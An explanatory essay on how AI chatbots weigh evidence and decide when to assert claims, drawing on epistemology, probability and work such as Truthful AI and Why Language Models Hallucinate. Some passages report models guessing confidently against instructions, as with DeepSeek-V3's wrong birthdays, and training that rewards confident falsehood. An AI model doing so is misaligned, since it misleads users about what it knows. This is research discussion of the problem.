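# Epistemic standards for AI systems and the filtering of misinformation from training data

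## What is an epistemic standard for an AI system, and where does it reside?

An epistemic standard is a rule for weighing evidence and deciding how much a claim needs before someone asserts it. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a civil court requires only the balance of probabilities, and a newspaper may require two independent sources before it prints an allegation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also make assertions, and they learned to do so from text that mixes knowledge with error, propaganda and advertising. Their answers therefore reflect some standard, whether or not anyone chose it.

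Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a glass of red wine a day protects the heart. Researchers still dispute this. For decades, studies that followed drinkers and non-drinkers found fewer heart attacks among moderate drinkers. Critics replied that the non-drinkers included people who had given up alcohol because they were already ill, and later studies using genetic differences between people mostly found little or no protection. A large randomised trial might have helped, but the US National Institutes of Health ended its trial in 2018 after an inquiry found that its staff had solicited money for it from alcohol producers.

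The chatbot could answer "yes", or "probably not", or "some older studies suggested so, but the link may not be causal". Each answer depends on decisions that the user never sees. Somebody chose the model's training texts, and that choice fixed the proportion of cardiology journals to lifestyle magazines and wine merchants' blogs. Training then gave some of those texts more influence over the answer than others, perhaps because they were better and perhaps only because there were more of them. The evidential weight of a piece of evidence is how much it should change confidence in a claim. Finally, how firmly the system answers depends on its assertion threshold, which is the confidence it must reach before it states a claim without qualification. A system with a low threshold will say "yes" where a more cautious system with the same evidence would hedge.

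### Falsehood, propaganda and interest

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. Propaganda is content made to serve a political actor's ends, and it may be true, false or selectively true. An interested source is one that gains if people believe its claim, such as a seller, a state or a party to a dispute.

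These categories partly overlap. In April 1943 German radio announced that the Soviet secret police had shot thousands of Polish officers and buried them in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. The story was propaganda, because the Nazi government promoted it to split the Allies, but it was also true. The Soviet government spread disinformation by blaming the Germans until 1990.

Honest people can mislead too. In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells contain 48 chromosomes. He miscounted in good faith, working with poor material, and textbooks repeated his figure for three decades, until Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan published the correct count of 46 in 1956. A filter aimed at deceit would have kept Painter's figure. Filtering out propaganda would also have caused errors, because it would have removed the truth about Katyn. A source's interest in being believed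 is a separate matter. A drug company gains if doctors believe in its drug, but it often also holds the best data on it.

### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

A system can go wrong in what it states, in what it believes, or in the fit between the two. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, gave each of these its own definition. For every statement S:

- a truthful system states S only if S is true;
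- an honest system states S only if it believes S;
- an undeluded system believes S only if S is true.

A biology lecturer who taught in 1940 that humans have 48 chromosomes was honest but deluded, and so not truthful. A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. A system that has no beliefs and never says anything is also trivially honest, undeluded and truthful, so Evans and colleagues want developers to pursue usefulness at the same time.

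It is unclear what beliefs, if any, a language model has. This is one reason Evans and colleagues would hold AI systems to truthfulness first, since an outsider can check a statement against the world without knowing what goes on inside the model. Their other reason is that if training rewards a system both for saying something false and for being honest, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Because perfect truthfulness is out of reach, they propose a narrower standard, a ban on "negligent falsehoods", which are roughly statements that a system could have recognised as too likely to be false.

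Developers don't all use the words this way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to behave, calls Claude "truthful" if it sincerely asserts only what it believes to be true. Under the definitions above, that is honesty, and a Claude that had learned Painter's number could meet this standard while telling everyone 48.

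Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of such claims that prove true. If a calibrated system calls a hundred claims "80% likely", about eighty of them should be true. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Calibration also doesn't determine when a system should state a claim without a caveat. Two systems might both correctly put the wine claim at 70%, yet one states it flatly while the other adds a warning. Evans and colleagues think the acceptable risk of falsehood should vary with the context, and that even a claim more likely true than false can be unacceptable if its wording suggests much more confidence than the claim deserves.

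Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to be calibrated to evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Under this standard, an official statement counts as evidence, possibly very strong evidence, but does not settle a question by itself.

### Weighing a piece of evidence

Probability theory has a measure of how strong a piece of evidence is. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. One multiplies the prior odds on the claim by this ratio to get the new odds:

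new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In this example with invented numbers, we start at even odds (1 to 1, or 50%) that wine protects the heart. A wine producers' association then issues a press release making that claim. It might do so with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so confidence rises to about 51%. Suppose instead that a well-run trial, by researchers with no stake in the result, finds fewer heart attacks among people assigned to drink wine. Such a trial might give this result with probability 0.80 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. The ratio is 16, so the odds become 16 to 1 and confidence rises to about 94%.

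The press release and the trial report may make the same assertion in the same words. They differ in how each would have looked had the claim been false, and that information is mostly absent from the text itself. If fifty websites reprint the press release without checking it, they would have reprinted it whether or not the claim was true, so the fifty pages together are hardly stronger evidence than the first. A system that counts pages will wrongly treat them as fifty independent sources.

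### The corpus and pretraining

Developers can set or shift a standard at several points in building a chatbot. The earliest is the choice of a corpus, the text the model learns from. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers then apply quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that decide which documents stay. Even a rule that drops pages full of repeated phrases affects which claims appear in the training data and how often. A page can also pass every test of writing quality and still contain false claims.

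Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. In this stage the model learns to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The lower the probability it gave to the actual continuation, the larger the penalty, which is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

Imagine a corpus in which 90% of the sentences that begin "The number of human chromosomes is" continue with 48 and 10% continue with 46, with nothing else to tell the sentences apart. If the model gives 48 a probability of q and 46 the rest, its average penalty is

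−0.9 ln(q) − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = 0.9. A model that matches the corpus in this way has an average penalty of about 0.33. A model that puts 90% on the correct answer has one of about 2.08, more than six times as much. Training would push it back towards 48. The number of chromosomes in a human cell appears nowhere in the formula. *Truthful AI* has an example from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which still repeated common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, even when users prompted it to answer accurately. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the general point bluntly: a model distinguishes more likely continuations from less likely ones, and does not distinguish true from false.

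The training objective does not itself distinguish true sentences from false ones, but real sentences come with context that helps a model tell conflicting claims apart. A model that predicts well will learn that a 1935 textbook gives the number of human chromosomes as 48 and a 2005 textbook gives it as 46. It can then retain both answers and produce either, depending on what sort of document the prompt resembles. Evans and colleagues report that accurate prompting improved GPT-3 a good deal. Truth may also have an advantage of its own, because true statements fit together and mistakes tend to differ from one another.

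Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on small models trained from scratch. Each mathematical problem in the main corpus appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured what share of the model's probability went to the correct solution rather than to any of the wrong solutions the error generator could have written. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model in this experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0%, while smaller models did not favor it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

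So correct answers had a modest advantage over scattered mistakes and none over an organised falsehood. One exception was a differently built false rule, which corrupted only the first step of a calculation and did lose to the truth. But in further tests on models of up to about 3 billion parameters, the correct share fell from 55% to 43% once the models could learn which wrong answer would appear in the corpus. These models are small by current standards, and arithmetic is very different from cardiology or war reporting, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a commercial chatbot. The direction of the effect is still worrying for anyone who hopes that errors in a corpus will cancel out, since people who spread disinformation usually try to keep their story consistent.

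### After pretraining

A pretrained model continues text. Post-training turns it into a system that answers questions, and has a large effect on how firmly it answers them. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. If the people judging the wine answers prefer confident ones, the assertion threshold falls, though nobody decided to lower it. Judges also can't reward accuracy they can't recognise, so someone who knows no cardiology will reward what looks like good cardiology. Evans and colleagues warn of a worse case, in which a developer trains a system on clicks and, perhaps unknowingly, gets falsehoods optimised for attention.

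Some developers also write their standards down. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls this document "an interface, not an implementation", meant mainly for human readers. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults in the Model Spec, and a user or a developer building on the model can change them only by explicit instruction. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) directed the model to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. This gives some guidance on the wine question but doesn't specify which sources are reliable.

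OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced a reorganisation of the Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the model should still approach questions objectively and should not adopt a slant because it guesses that the user would like one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

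A written norm affects a model only through training or an instruction at answer time. Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, and Askell and colleagues say that its content shapes Claude's behaviour. OpenAI concedes that training can lag behind its Model Spec and even teach behaviour that contradicts it. In OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s per cent.

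The last opportunity comes while the model is answering. In retrieval, the system fetches documents, such as by web search, and the model reads them before it replies. This can bring in a cardiology review that appeared after training ended. It can also bring in the wine merchant's page if that page ranks well, which makes the search engine's ranking part of the chatbot's standard of evidence. The model still has to decide how much weight to give each page. Anthropic lists advice on how to weight search results of differing reliability among the more specific guidelines it might give Claude.

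Because so many people shape a chatbot, the standard it applies may be one that nobody wrote. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, calls such unstated rules "implicit epistemic policies" and reports a preregistered study that reveals some of them. The study asked chatbots to rate the strength of short policy arguments, attributing each argument to different sources in separate requests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave the same national-security argument an average of 0.359 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. A general bias against CODEPINK can't explain this, because a civil-rights argument got 0.742 and 0.721 under the same two names. Loi finds support for the explanation that the model marks an argument down when it seems an odd thing for that source to say, but the study doesn't isolate this from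 other explanations. The study also had no version without a named source, so it can't show whether one group was penalised or the other favoured. Two of the six systems tested, including GPT-4o, showed only small effects.

It is not clear that GPT-6 Sol broke a rule here. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told the model to ignore irrelevant details, giving the example that a proof of Pythagoras' theorem should get the same mark whether Mike or Maria submits it. A reader can check a proof line by line, so the name adds nothing. Much of what people ask chatbots about can't be checked that way, and in those cases, as Loi argues, the evidence includes who is speaking and what they stand to lose by saying it.

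## Should the standard of evidence be the same in every context?

In October 1995 a criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murdering Nicole Brown Simpson and Ronald Goldman. Sixteen months later a civil jury found him liable for Goldman's death. The civil jury had heard some new evidence, including testimony from Simpson himself, but both verdicts could have been correct without it. A juror who was 80% confident that Simpson was the killer should have voted to acquit him in the first trial and to hold him liable in the second.

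When people say that standards of evidence depend on context, they may mean that the truth varies, that the weight of the evidence varies, or that the confidence needed to assert something varies. In the Simpson case, the civil jury needed less confidence than the criminal jury to find against him, but whether he killed Goldman and how strongly a given bloodstain supported that conclusion were the same in both trials. A chatbot could likewise require more confidence in some contexts than in others while treating truth and the weight of evidence as the same in all of them.

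### How sure must a system be before it asserts something?

Suppose that a true statement brings a benefit b, a false statement does harm c, and saying nothing counts as zero. If a system has confidence p in a claim, the expected value of stating it is

p × b − (1 − p) × c

which is above zero when

p > c / (b + c)

The assertion threshold is the confidence above which stating an answer is expected to do more good than harm. It equals c/(b + c), where b is the good a right answer does and c is the harm a wrong one does. Set b at 1. A wrong answer to a trivia question does roughly as much harm as a right one does good, so c is also 1 and the threshold is 0.5. A wrong dose for a child's medicine does much more harm. If c is 19, the threshold is 0.95. Suppose a chatbot is 80% confident of both answers. Stating the trivia answer has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and stating the dose has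 one of 0.8 − (0.2 × 19) = −3.0. The chatbot should state the trivia answer without qualification but not the dose, although it weighed the evidence for both in the same way.

Only the ratio of c to b matters here, so high stakes don't raise the threshold if the benefit of being right grows in proportion to the harm of being wrong. Silence can also do harm, and if that harm is d, the threshold falls to (c − d) / (b + c). For a parent who is hours from a doctor, d might be 10, which would lower the threshold for the dose from 0.95 to 0.45. In practice, a chatbot would usually do better to give the answer and say how uncertain it is, an option the formula leaves out.

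The threshold can also differ between statements on the same topic. Saying "These mushrooms are safe to eat" requires very high confidence, but saying "Don't eat these, they might be poisonous" requires very little, because a person who heeds a false warning loses only a meal.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual tests of language models reward a confidence threshold of zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess is worth making. DeepSeek-V3 guessed when they asked it for Kalai's birthday, even though they told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

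Their remedy is to announce a confidence target t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. This is the assertion threshold worked backwards. With b = 1 and c = t/(1 − t), the threshold c/(1 + c) comes out as exactly t. Take a model that is 80% confident:

- At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so answering is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and the model should answer.
- At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, so answering is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 points and the model should say "I don't know".

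The September 2025 version of the paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which doesn't fit its own formula. With a penalty of 2, a model would gain by answering whenever it was more than 67% confident.

Later work has used the idea in two ways. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that retrieve documents before they answer, and deducts 4 points for an error, which puts the break-even point at 0.8. The systems aren't told about the penalty, so the score reflects the threshold they already had. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) instead states the penalty in the prompt and changes only that number between runs. A model that adapts its threshold properly should decline more questions as the penalty rises.

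Kalai and colleagues want tests to state their confidence threshold openly because the ideal penalty for errors depends on the problem, the application and the users, and nobody could agree on one penalty for every test. That works for an exam, but a nurse and a quiz player may ask a chatbot the same question about a drug, and neither will specify a threshold. The chatbot can guess one from the rest of the conversation. It can also report its confidence and let each user apply their own threshold, though Kalai and colleagues note that this can produce very strange sentences, such as a claim to be 1/365 certain of someone's birthday.

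### Does "know" mean the same thing everywhere?

Philosophers have debated a similar question for decades, mostly by asking when someone counts as knowing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* recounts an early example from Hector-Neri Castañeda. What counts as knowing that Columbus reached America on 12 October 1492 might differ between a television quiz, a school essay and a dispute with a distinguished historian who argues for 11 October.

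Contextualism holds that the standard a person must meet for the sentence "she knows" to be true depends on the context in which someone says it. The best-known argument for it comes from Keith DeRose, who tells two stories about a bank. *The Intuitive Basis for Contextualism* (Pynn, 2016) quotes both in full. In each story, Keith and his wife drive past their bank on a Friday, see long queues, and think about coming back on Saturday to deposit their pay. Keith was there on a Saturday two weeks ago and found it open. In the first story, not much depends on the deposit, and he says "I know it'll be open". In the second, a large and important cheque will bounce unless they deposit their pay before Monday. His wife points out that banks change their hours and asks whether he knows. He is as confident as in the first story, but he says that he doesn't know and had better go in and check.

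The argument then runs as follows:

1. Keith's "I know" in the first story seems true and appropriate, and so does his "I don't know" in the second.
2. We should accept what seems true to competent speakers unless someone can explain why it misleads us.
3. So both of his claims are true.
4. His evidence is the same in both stories, and so is the fact that the bank will be open.
5. The best explanation is that "know" demands more in the second story than in the first.

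Contextualism is a theory about the threshold for using the word "know", and nothing in this argument makes truth or the weight of evidence depend on context. Whether a cheque might bounce has no effect on whether the bank opens on Saturday, and a visit two weeks ago is equally good evidence of its opening hours either way.

Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, proposed a kind of contextualism that doesn't use a sliding scale of justification. He defined knowledge this way: a person knows a claim if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which the claim is false, except those that we are properly ignoring. Her evidence eliminates a possibility if her experience or memory would have been different had that possibility been real. Context determines what we may ignore, within limits. We may never ignore the possibility that is actually the case, so nobody can know a falsehood in any context.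 But once we take seriously possibilities such as CIA plots or hallucinogens in the tap water, we lose our everyday knowledge, because our evidence doesn't eliminate them.

Lewis had a good reason to avoid the sliding scale. If you hold one ticket in a fair lottery of a million, you can be 99.9999% confident that it will lose, but you don't know that it will. The assertion threshold has a similar problem. The formula allows a chatbot to say flatly before the draw that "your ticket will lose" unless the harm of being wrong is about a million times the benefit of being right, and most people would find that assertion odd. The chatbot can instead say that the ticket will almost certainly lose, which is true and just as useful.

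Lewis's account also applies when a user asks, "But how do you know that the Moon landings weren't staged?" If he is right, merely raising the possibility may make it harder to say truly that we *know* they weren't, but it provides no evidence that they were. A chatbot that became less confident in the landings whenever someone suggested a conspiracy would be mistaking a change in how people use "know" for a change in the evidence.

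Invariantists reply that the standard for knowing stays fixed and only the standard for appropriately claiming to know changes. In Pynn's example of a true but improper claim, you tell a friend who has run out of petrol that there is a filling station round the corner, without mentioning that it closed months ago. An invariantist can similarly say that Keith knows in both bank stories, but that saying so in the second would suggest to his wife that there is no need to check. DeRose answers that the invariantist must also explain why Keith's "I don't know", which is false on this view, seems true to so many of us.

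Jonathan Schaffer and Joshua Knobe argued from surveys in 2012 that ordinary people don't share the intuitions on which the contextualist argument depends. Pynn replies that two of the four surveys they cited asked whether the character knows, not whether what he says is true. The only one that presented the bank stories more or less as DeRose wrote them gave a neutral result. Two later studies found that people called both of Keith's claims true, "I know" when little was at stake and "I don't know" when much was. One of these studies also found that people accepted the reverse. Pynn thinks this is good news for contextualists, but it could equally mean that people go along with whatever a speaker says, which would make the survey poor evidence for any theory of knowledge.

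Stanley, in *Knowledge And Practical Interests*, argues instead that whether someone knows a claim depends partly on how much is at stake for that person at the time, whatever the stakes for the speaker. Suppose a stranger with no cheque to worry about says that Keith, in the second story, knows the bank will be open. A contextualist can hold that the stranger's statement is true, but Stanley would call it false because Keith does have a cheque to worry about. Stanley's view draws on the idea that if you know something, you may act on it. Keith shouldn't act as if the bank will be open, so he doesn't know that it will be.

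Brown (2008) criticizes this line of thought in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*. One reason to doubt it is that people often seem to know things they must still check. A pilot who watched the ground crew fill the tanks knows they are full, but she should go through the checklist anyway.

Brian Weatherson defends a version of the view that fits the threshold formula closely. In *Defending Interest Relative Invariantism* he describes a man who could look up a shop on his phone but walks on without checking. If the man is right about where the shop is, he gains a few seconds of undistracted walking. If he is wrong, he has to wander round a few blocks, which is easily twenty times as bad. With b = 1 and c = 20 the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.952, and his confidence is at most 0.95. So he should check, and for Weatherson this means he doesn't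 know where the shop is. The long odds take away his knowledge even though hardly anything is at stake. In *Interests*, Anisa knows from a book that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415, but she stops knowing it when she joins a game in which relying on that date is a risk she can avoid and gains nothing by taking.

Many people will find it hard to believe that Anisa stopped knowing a historical fact because she sat down to play a game. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* found a similar tension in ordinary judgement, in a survey of 17 populations in 11 countries. When a character's evidence was fixed, raising the stakes made no detectable difference to whether people said that the character knew. But people said the character needed to collect more evidence when more was at stake. A chatbot that can search should likewise look further before it answers the medicine question, which changes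 its evidence without changing how much weight each piece carries.

MacFarlane (2004), in *The Assessment Sensitivity of Knowledge Attributions*, argues that each of the standard theories explains part of how we use "know" but struggles with the rest, and proposes instead that the truth of a knowledge claim depends on the context of the person assessing it. The dispute is still open, but a chatbot's developer doesn't have to wait for it to be settled, because all these philosophers can agree that Keith should go in and check, and none of them thinks that the importance of his cheque changes the bank's opening hours.

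### Does the cost of error belong in science?

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), by the philosopher Richard Rudner, argues that scientists need a threshold for evidence and can't set one without ethics. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. No evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so to accept one is to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements in their capacity as scientists. Philosophers now call this the problem of inductive risk.

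One objection is that scientists could report the probability and leave others to decide how to act on it. Rudner replied that to report a probability of p is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. His reply seems right, but it weakens the objection less than he thought. Reporting 80% when the figure should have been 78% is usually much less harmful than declaring a dangerous drug safe.

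Wavell objected that Rudner had shown only that ethics matters when people accept a hypothesis for social or medical purposes, not when they accept it purely to advance knowledge. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics were right to attack the original argument, but offers a new argument for its conclusion that applies to scientists who advise on policy. A chatbot that answers a question about a drug is more like the adviser than the pure researcher, because the person asking may well take the drug.

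The danger in letting values influence the standard of evidence is that they may be mistaken for evidence. Heather Douglas, who argues against the value-free ideal in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, allows values an indirect role in deciding how much evidence is enough, but not a direct role as reasons to believe a claim. For example, if a vaccine scare would lead to deaths, that is a good reason to demand strong evidence before announcing that a vaccine causes harm. But it is not evidence that the vaccine is harmless, and a chatbot that treated it as such would give wrong probabilities to a doctor who asked for them.

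Even a threshold set in the approved way involves a moral choice. Audi notes that if good scientific method requires moral judgements, people can't use that method to decide neutrally between certain moral views. Choosing the numbers b and c raises the same problem. A developer who treats making a false claim about vaccines as worse than wrongly withholding a true one has judged how much weight to give harm to different people. Others should be able to find out what that judgement was.

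### Are the rules of evidence themselves local?

Relativists about epistemic norms go further, and hold that what counts as good evidence depends on the community. The philosopher Paul Boghossian describes their position in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) and argues against it. Relativists say there are no absolute facts about which beliefs a piece of evidence justifies. When someone says that evidence justifies a belief, her claim can be true only relative to the system of rules she accepts. There are many such systems, and relativists hold that none is more correct than the others.

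The standard illustration is the dispute over whether the Earth orbits the Sun. Galileo relied on his telescope, while Cardinal Bellarmine treated scripture as evidence about the heavens. If Galileo defends observation by pointing to its past successes, he relies on observation to do so, just as Bellarmine could cite scripture to defend scripture. Relativists conclude that neither man can show his rules are better without assuming them.

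Boghossian replies that the rules in a system, such as "seeing something justifies believing that it is there", are themselves claims about what justifies what. A relativist who thinks that no such claim is true must think that her own rules are untrue, and it is hard to see why she should follow them. She could say that the rules hold only relative to her system, but then the same question arises about the rules of that system, and so on without end. Boghossian answers the charge of circularity by arguing that we may rely on our own rules until we have a good reason to doubt them. Meeting a community with different rules and far better science could be such a reason. He also denies that Bellarmine had a fundamentally different system from Galileo's. Bellarmine trusted his eyes to read the Bible and to tell whether it was raining. He disagreed with Galileo about whether the Bible was the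 word of God, and ordinary evidence, such as who wrote it and when, bears on that.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, are much closer to the relativist. Their paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, is about how AI systems can behave appropriately in different settings. They describe a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent, and a norm as behaviour that a community encourages through customary approval and disapproval. They include the rules of logic and evidence among such norms. At one time scripture may be the only acceptable source of knowledge, and at another it may be scientific or journalistic research. Justifying a claim to a group means offering support that is acceptable under the group's norms. Leibo and colleagues resist saying that any of these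 norms is better than another from a "view from nowhere".

This is largely convincing as a description of how people settle arguments, and it includes a useful warning. Leibo and colleagues cite a study in which many different groups agreed that chatbots should put factuality first, but they doubt that those groups would have agreed on the facts, such as who won the 2020 US election. A developer therefore learns little from finding that everyone wants factual answers.

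A community can still weigh evidence in a way that serves its goals badly. Leibo and colleagues themselves allow that we can grade norms by how well they serve a goal. Their example is forecasting, where people have learned to predict better by putting numbers on their beliefs and revising them as news comes in. Forecasters are graded against what happened, and a community's approval doesn't make a forecast accurate. So for anyone who wants accurate predictions, some ways of weighing evidence are better than others, wherever that person lives. The relativist has a stronger case about which goals to choose, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a drug works has usually already chosen accuracy.

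### Courts, scripture and custom

Courts seem to offer the best evidence that standards vary, and much of the variation fits the threshold formula. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. In a civil case, wrongly favouring the defendant is about as bad as wrongly favouring the claimant, so the threshold is about 50%.

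But courts also refuse to hear some evidence at all, such as a murder weapon that the police found in an illegal search. The weapon is still informative and would still convince a historian, but the judge excludes it to discourage illegal searches. A chatbot asked about the case has no such reason to ignore it. If the court acquitted the defendant, the chatbot should report the acquittal without claiming that he didn't commit the murder.

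Science's conventional thresholds are easy to misread. Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the common significance levels of 5%, 1% and 0.3%. The 5% level limits how often a test will find an effect where none exists, but Rudner takes it to mean that a scientist who uses it will be wrong one time in twenty. Suppose researchers test 100 drugs at the 5% level, 10 of the drugs work, and the test detects 80% of those. On average, they will pick out 8 drugs that work and 4.5 that don't, so more than a third of their discoveries will be false. "Statistically significant" therefore doesn't mean "95% likely to be true", and a chatbot shouldn't assert a finding just because it is statistically significant.

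Religious topics often raise different kinds of question. Jewish dietary law forbids eating prawns, and a Hindu or an atheist can agree that it does. Whether someone may eat prawns depends on which law is meant, much as the side of the road to drive on depends on the country. Whether a flood once covered the whole Earth is a question about the past, and rock layers provide the same evidence whoever is asking. Whether God exists is harder, because thoughtful people who know the same arguments disagree about how much they prove. A chatbot has little basis for a flat answer to that question and would do better to set out the arguments.

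The true answer to a question about custom can depend on where it is asked. Leibo and colleagues cite a finding that Japanese people sit farther apart in conversation than Venezuelans do, with Americans in between, so "How close should I sit?" has different true answers in Tokyo and Caracas. The best source also depends on the subject. A grandmother in Caracas is an excellent source on local manners but a poor one on the causes of cancer. A universal rule for weighing evidence therefore can't be a fixed ranking of sources. It can be to judge each source by how likely it would be to make a claim if the claim were false, which will depend on the subject.

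### A user with his own standard of proof

Suppose a user writes that in his community, the word of three respected elders settles a matter. All three say that a certain root cures malaria, and he wants the chatbot to say so without caveats. The chatbot can truthfully tell him that the matter is settled under his community's rule, but it can't infer from this that the root cures malaria.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the root has a 10% chance of working before any elder vouches for it. Each elder would vouch for it with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.6 if it doesn't, because many fevers pass anyway, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. If the three elders judged independently, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 3.4 to 9, and confidence rises to 27%. If all three learned of the cure from the same healer, their testimony is little more evidence than one elder's, and confidence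 stays near 14%. The chatbot should not assert that the root works in either case.

The user may want to change the threshold and say that he accepts the risk. He has some say over this when the risk is his own, and he is entitled to ask for a best guess instead of a cautious refusal. But the best guess is still that the root doesn't work. If he plans to give it to his daughter, the risk isn't only his to accept.

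He could also offer better evidence, such as a record of how often these elders have been right about other remedies. A chatbot should take that seriously. In the early 1970s, the Chinese scientist Tu Youyou was searching traditional remedies for a malaria drug and followed a fourth-century text that recommended soaking sweet wormwood in water. Her work led to artemisinin, which became one of the main treatments for the disease. The old text was a good reason to test the plant, but telling patients that it worked required the test results.

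The user may fairly object that the calculation began at 10%, which the formula didn't require. The wine trial with a likelihood ratio of 16 takes someone who starts at 50% to 94%, but takes someone who starts at 10% only to 64%, even though both weigh the trial identically. More evidence will usually bring their estimates together, but on many questions there isn't much more, and a chatbot that gives both people the same number has to start from someone's initial odds.

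## What would fixed epistemic norms say, and do models keep to them?

An anchored norm is an epistemic rule written down in advance and meant to apply to every user, topic and language. In 2021, for example, Evans and colleagues proposed a ban on negligent falsehoods and worked out how evaluators could judge whether a chatbot had broken it.

### The ban on negligent falsehoods

Suppose a user complains about something a chatbot told him. The evaluators first work out what the chatbot claimed. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest but false if it means largest by volume. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring each reading's accuracy from 0 to 1 and weighting the scores by how likely listeners are to understand the statement that way. If 80% of listeners would think of height, the statement scores (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.8. The evaluators also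 split a longer statement into separate claims, so a book containing one serious falsehood doesn't pass just because the rest of it is true.

They then ask whether the claim is unacceptably likely to be false. They may use everything known by the time of the complaint, including facts that emerged after the chatbot answered. This step applies an assertion threshold that varies with the context.

Finally, they ask whether an AI system could have recognised the risk when it made the claim. A chatbot that said today that humans have 48 chromosomes would be negligent. Had a chatbot existed in 1940, the same claim would have been false but not negligent, because textbooks then gave that number.

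One way to judge negligence is to see what similar systems would say. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a chatbot that sells hats claims that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB band. The claim was negligent if almost all other sales chatbots would describe the hats more accurately or say they don't know. Evaluators could also train benchmark systems to predict the accuracy scores that the evaluators give, and call a claim negligent only if both the evaluators' score and the benchmark systems' score are below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the evaluators give the hat claim 0.02. The claim is negligent if the benchmark systems give it 0.1, but an understandable mistake if they give it 0.7.

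Neither method depends on how capable the particular chatbot is, because otherwise a company could escape blame by deploying one that seemed stupid. A company also can't escape blame by withholding the hats' test results from its chatbot. If it should have supplied them, it is as responsible as if the chatbot had them.

The comparison with other AI systems is the weak point, because they learn from much of the same web. If the same false story is in every training corpus, the comparison systems may well repeat it, and the evaluators will then find no negligence. Evans and colleagues notice a similar problem when systems share an incentive, as all hat sellers do, and suggest that the evaluators build their own comparison system. That addresses the shared incentive, but the evaluators' system would still need training data, which could contain the same false story.

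On some questions the evaluators won't know the answer either. Economists disagree about how much minimum wages affect employment, and neither side is making an obvious error. Evans and colleagues would let the evaluators treat a flat claim such as "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" as negligent. They would permit a chatbot to say that minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, as long as it adds that many people read the evidence differently. They would even let it say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it also says that almost every scientist disagrees. They would allow this because the accepted view is sometimes wrong, and a rule against questioning it would make the mistake harder to discover.

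A claim can include a probability and still be incautious. Suppose a chatbot says it has "considered all relevant evidence" and found that God is exactly 72% likely to exist. It is claiming to know a great deal, and under this proposal its claim could be negligent whether the right figure is higher or lower.

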